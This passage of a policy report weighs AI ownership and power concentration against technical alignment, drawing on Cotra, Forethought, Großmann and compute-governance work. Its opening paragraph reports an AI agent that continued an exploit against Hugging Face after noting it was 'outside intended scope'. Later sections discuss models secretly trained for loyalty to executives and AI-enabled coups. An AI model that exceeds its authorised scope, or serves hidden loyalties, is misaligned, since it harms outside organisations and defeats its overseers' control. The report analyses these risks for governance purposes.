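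The incidents of 2026 lend this some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not want their agents to attack other organisations. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which one agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. An owner devoted to the public could have had the same trouble with that agent. But present methods usually do make models follow instructions, and the companies contained the agents, though neither fact shows what would happen with a superintelligence.

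Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, and suggest that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international supervision. Companies and governments would have to give up something they want to build, and each can reason that a rival will build it anyway. Owners' incentives therefore affect whether a superintelligence is built, though the owner's character may be irrelevant once one exists.

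This reply succeeds only in part, because people may build dangerous systems without selfish motives. Suppose a developer sincerely puts the risk of disaster at 2% and hopes that AI will cure major diseases. That developer may go ahead for the public's sake, like the owner in the earlier example who estimates a harm of 50 as only 5. If most developers are like this, convincing evidence of danger would restrain them more than a change in incentives. Changing incentives would work better if most developers already accept that the danger is high and continue because of competition. We can't reliably tell which is true from public statements, because developers could say the same things in either case.

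### Governments as owners

Governments already have armies, police and prisons, which AI companies lack. Obedient AI would add to those powers, so it is reasonable to worry more about presidents than about chief executives.

Estimates in an essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, fit this view. The essay puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Company leaders account for about 8 percentage points of that, and all other routes account for around 15.

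The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment. Someone who gives a 40% chance to both happening would put the overall risk at about 9%, including about 3% through company leaders. If the same person saw a 30% chance of superintelligence arriving without alignment, they could reasonably worry more about failed alignment. The figures are therefore compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's position, which concerns superintelligence without alignment.

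The figures also rest on personal judgement, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Other informed people could choose very different numbers. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post, gives a probability above 50% that the current course leads to stable autocracy by default. Its author relies on a simulation in which the chance to intervene closes around 2027, and expects the post to be wrong in specific ways. Both forecasts are judgements rather than measurements, though they address different questions.

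The limit of 25 people also means that the 23% excludes a future run by a few hundred executives and officials, even though most people would have no say in it.

Even if the estimates are accurate, company leaders still account for about a third of the danger. The other routes may also involve companies. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* warns that senior officials in AI projects or governments could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them to stage a coup. It recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing frontier systems with several parties, and having governments buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier.

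A government could also take over the companies. A reader called Linch, commenting on the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's essay *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), wrote that partial or full nationalisation seemed much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then set the models' goals and control their release.

Such a government would be an owner in the sense used here, because it would have the final say over how the models are trained and used. The objection therefore weakens the case for blaming private companies in particular, but not the case that ownership matters. However, if the owner is defined this broadly, as whoever controls the AI, it is almost true by definition that the owner matters. The proposition is substantial only if it also includes the claims that few people have this control, that little constrains them, and that their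 interests conflict with the public's.

### Could a company overpower nations?

Cotra's essay explains how a company might gain more power than a government. The leading American developers have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, and customers can switch between them fairly easily. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months becomes a much larger lead in capability.

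For example, suppose that some measure of capability doubles every four months and one company is three months ahead, so its score is about 1.7 times its rival's. If AI research speeds up tenfold and the rival follows the same path three months later, the leader's score will be about 180 times higher once both are in the fast phase, even though its lead is still three months. The same reasoning applies to the measured lag of open-weight models. These models would offer little protection if a few months were enough to gain decisive power.

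Cotra argues that governments will increasingly depend on AI to defend them against other AI. They may need it to find software flaws, detect fraud and counter drones. If one company's system is far ahead of all others, nothing else may be good enough to check it. Her example is having to rely on Claude for protection from Claude. A company could sell its system to the government while training it to be loyal to the chief executive, or keep the system secret and use it to develop weapons.

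The obvious obstacle to such a plan is the company's physical dependence on others. Anthropic, for instance, owns almost no chips, and every developer needs electricity, buildings and employees within reach of the police. A government could cut off the power if it realised in time what was happening, but it might hesitate if its own defences ran on the company's models. The outcome depends heavily on how fast capability grows, as Cotra acknowledges, and on how quickly a company could turn a lead in software into weapons and factories. Nobody has measured either under the conditions she describes.

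She sees a problem with keeping several companies level with one another. A close race leaves each of them less time for alignment, so a measure against one danger could make the other worse. She is more interested in two rules:

- Companies would have to offer for sale any model that they use internally.
- Companies would have to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them to do otherwise.

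The first rule would make it hard for a company to keep a decisive advantage to itself. It would also have forced Anthropic either to sell the original Claude Mythos to everyone or not to use it at all. Anthropic had restricted the model because it was so good at finding ways into other people's software. A version of the rule that gave several governments or vetted organisations access would reduce this problem, but someone would have to decide who qualified.

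The second rule would work only as well as the law. In China, an AI that obeyed the law would censor on the state's behalf. Even in a democracy, an AI that obeyed the law could do everything for its owner that the law permits, which in much of the world includes running Mark's recommender. The rule would help most against a coup, since coups are illegal almost everywhere.

Cotra says both rules would need a third party to check compliance. They would limit what a bad owner could do without relying on owners to be good. Another reader, Nate Sharpe, suggested stopping before AI research reaches these trade-offs. This would also need someone to enforce it.

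### Compute as a means of control

Concentrated compute could make AI easier to control, because inspectors would have fewer places to look. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) develops this case. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. Regulators can detect large data centres, deny people access to chips, and measure computing power. A few companies also dominate several steps in making the chips.

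Sastry and colleagues describe three ways regulators could use this advantage. They could see who is building powerful AI, for instance by keeping an international register of chips or requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. They could direct compute towards beneficial projects. And they could enforce rules, by designing chips that cannot connect into very large clusters or by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run.

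How visible a run would be depends on its size. The table below converts the earlier compute estimates into the number of H100s a developer would need to finish each run in 90 days. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 161,000 |
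| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 21,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 |
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10²³ | 160 |

A cluster of 161,000 H100s is hard to hide, but Kimi K2.5 needed only 1,900, about one in 8,500 of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents probably running at the end of 2025. An inspector would struggle to find so few by searching but could learn about them from the cloud company that rented them out. Concentrated ownership makes this easier because a few large companies hold most of the records.

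Controlling compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve, since dangerous models will need fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach, along with specialised models that are dangerous despite using little compute, and developers who evade the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares's suggested threshold of eight chips would catch far more of these projects, but it would also put many universities and ordinary businesses under international supervision. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy.

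Sastry and colleagues warn that the approach may also centralise power, the danger it is meant to prevent, because whoever can refuse permission for a training run could refuse it to rivals or critics. They call for safeguards on how officials use these controls.

Regulators also learn very little from chip counts about whom a model serves. A regulator who knew the size of Mark's training run would not know that he had told the model to maximise engagement. Central compute can help prevent a secret or reckless project, but regulators would need access to objectives, internal tests and company decisions to address harms that an owner profits from.

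Concentration gives the public an opportunity for oversight but doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. A few large owners are easier to control than thousands of small ones if regulators are independent and well informed, but the same concentration works in the owners' favour if they influence the regulators. Developers have weakened some American state laws and lost fights over others, which suggests that neither outcome is certain.

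### The case for spreading AI more widely

Supporters of dispersal argue that it prevents anyone from having a monopoly to abuse. Basu notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when it had a monopoly on them, and that restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and others had acquired them. He suggests that the same logic may apply to AI.

The comparison with nuclear weapons supports having a few rivals more than it supports wide dispersal. Nuclear deterrence involves a few governments that can usually identify an attacker and retaliate, whereas a person who uses an open model for hacking may be anonymous and have little to lose. The number of nuclear powers stayed small partly because states controlled the materials needed to make a bomb, and Sastry and colleagues want similar control over chips. A single use of atomic bombs, at the end of a world war, is also weak evidence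 for a general rule.

The dispute over dispersal became prominent in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and some US officials called for restrictions on Chinese models. A joint industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. It also asked them to distinguish distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, from the unlawful extraction of a model. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) cites Business Insider's count of 32 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Cisco and DoorDash. Google signed the day after that count. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter.

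Many signatories had a commercial interest in what they were asking for. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out computers that customers can run them on, and DoorDash saves money by using an open model. OpenAI's interest is less clear, because it keeps its leading models closed and an open rival could take its customers. Altman said on a podcast that the choice was "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and that trading liberty for safety had always been a long-term loss.

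Anthropic's position also fits its interests. It argues that more capable models need stronger safeguards, and it sells access to closed models that compete with cheaper open ones. It spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Both sides have commercial motives, which is a reason to examine their arguments separately from their sincerity.

Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objects that two apparently opposed industry letters point towards the same future. Even with open weights, companies still make the largest decisions, such as what to train and whether to publish it. But published weights let users escape a particular owner's instructions and prices, which a closed model does not.

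#### Dispersing decisions

Dispersal can also mean letting more people govern a system. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) proposes using blockchains, which are shared digital records that no single party can easily alter. Members of an organisation run on a blockchain could vote on which AI projects to fund and who may use the results. The paper's example is the 4,000 Google employees who persuaded the company to give up a military contract in 2018. The employees had no binding vote, so Google's managers could reverse that decision at any time.

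Clifton and colleagues worked at Algovera, a company in this business that also funded the paper, but they are frank about the risks. One person can hold many anonymous accounts and outvote everyone else. Any member asked to vote on a dangerous discovery could leak it. Large groups may fail to agree on problems that cross borders, as with climate change. A system running on a blockchain would be hard to shut down. Informal surveys found that 79% of participants in such organisations were men aged 20 to 40, so giving more people a vote does not ensure that the voters represent the people the AI affects.

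The effects of decentralisation therefore depend on what is spread. Once a developer publishes weights, nobody can recall every copy. Several bodies can share authority, however, while the chips stay in a few places where inspectors can watch them. One option that Sastry and colleagues describe, having several parties approve large training runs, would combine central compute with divided control.

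Some industry leaders have accepted a version of this idea in principle, though their statements don't give anyone else a vote. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported slowing AI provided that a handful of entities could not control the mechanism. Dario Amodei said he would accept some form of joint governance by democratic governments.

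The choice between openness and restriction also depends on how well people can defend themselves. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, concludes that open-weight models help prevent concentration of power but need strong defences against misuse. If defenders can repair software before attackers exploit its flaws, publishing a capable model does less harm to the public. GLM-5.3 was able to turn Firefox security fixes into attacks before users had updated, which suggests that attackers can still be faster in at least some cases.

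### Why neither kind of alignment is enough

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that neither better training nor better owners could solve the problem once and for all. In his view, human values do not provide a single fixed target, developers cannot guarantee that a system will meet a target in every situation, and systems that each meet their target can still cause harm together.

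The first point implies that owners can influence people without having to persuade them openly, which ordinary definitions of alignment leave out. An AI system can change the values by which people later judge it, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". If a popular chatbot gradually made people more comfortable with machines making decisions for them, it might score as better aligned in surveys each year even if its behaviour had not changed.

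For the second point, he relies partly on results from computer science. For a simple kind of neural network, checking whether it satisfies a given alignment property for every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. For sufficiently general programs, the problem is undecidable, so no method can always give the right answer. These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that they don't rule out checking particular systems or narrow properties. Engineers also build safe bridges without testing every possible load. The results count mainly against the hope that a single proof could end the danger, a hope he finds in MIRI's call to halt AI "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

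Rare failures also add up. A system that fails once in a million uses would fail a thousand times a day if people used it a billion times daily. Whether these failures do lasting damage depends on institutions as well as the model, since someone has to notice them, compensate the victims and stop the system if necessary.

His third point, the most relevant to ownership, is that two rival companies' AIs might each obey their managers perfectly while competition between them harms people outside both companies. Großmann therefore wants technical alignment to complement political and institutional measures rather than replace them.

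A simple calculation illustrates this view. Let a be the chance that people can steer a powerful AI, and b the chance that those who steer it serve broad interests or that institutions make them do so. If a good outcome requires both, and the two are independent, its probability is a × b. If a is 30% and b is 60%, that probability is 18%. Raising a by ten percentage points brings it to 24%, while raising b by the same amount brings it to 21%. If the two values were swapped, raising b would help more.

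Someone who thinks steering is more likely to fail will therefore call the technical problem central, while someone who trusts the engineers but not the owners will call ownership central. They may disagree only about the values of a and b. The calculation omits one effect that favours the fourth proposition. Owners who care about the public may also work harder on steering, so changing their incentives could raise both a and b. If each rose by ten percentage points, the chance of a good outcome would be 28%.

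Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that aligned superintelligence could help with many problems, but some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be feasible only before it arrives. A government or company that already had a decisive advantage would have little reason to negotiate. If this is right, people cannot safely wait for a technical solution to the control problem before dealing with ownership.

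### Facts and definitions

Most of the disagreements about the fourth proposition are factual, although several concern events that have not happened:

| Disagreement | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Whether extra effort can make advanced AI reliably obedient | Whether training methods keep working as models become better than their overseers |
| Whether a lead of months could become decisive | How much AI speeds up AI research, and how soon this produces physical power |
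| Whether companies or governments are the greater danger | Who can give final instructions to the most capable systems, and who can stop them |
| Whether central compute improves oversight | Whether regulators gain access and use it against large owners |
| Whether open weights make people safer | Whether defenders or attackers benefit more from them |

On Bostrom's narrower definition, the control problem is to make AI do what its designers intend. Harm from an obedient system then belongs to the political problem and has no bearing on whether ownership is central to control. The case in which AI does not follow orders is still relevant, because incentives influence how carefully developers work on control. Someone can therefore accept this definition and consistently believe that owners' incentives are central, provided that extra effort on control would make a large difference.

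If the control problem includes making AI serve the public, as it does in this report, both cases count. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this definition and still call ownership secondary, since they think nobody will be able to choose whom a superintelligence serves. They would still disagree with Cotra about priorities even if they all agreed on terms.

Some people doubt that the distinction between the two problems is useful. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing the 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, records the complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so it might be unclear at the time which was in charge. Another complaint is that the answer would hardly matter, because most of the future's value would be lost either way.

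The two outcomes could look much the same to someone who has no share in the power, but they call for different precautions, because better training would not stop an owner from ordering a coup and a law against coups would not stop an AI that ignored its owner. How people define the problem can therefore affect which precautions get attention. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-driven power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time.
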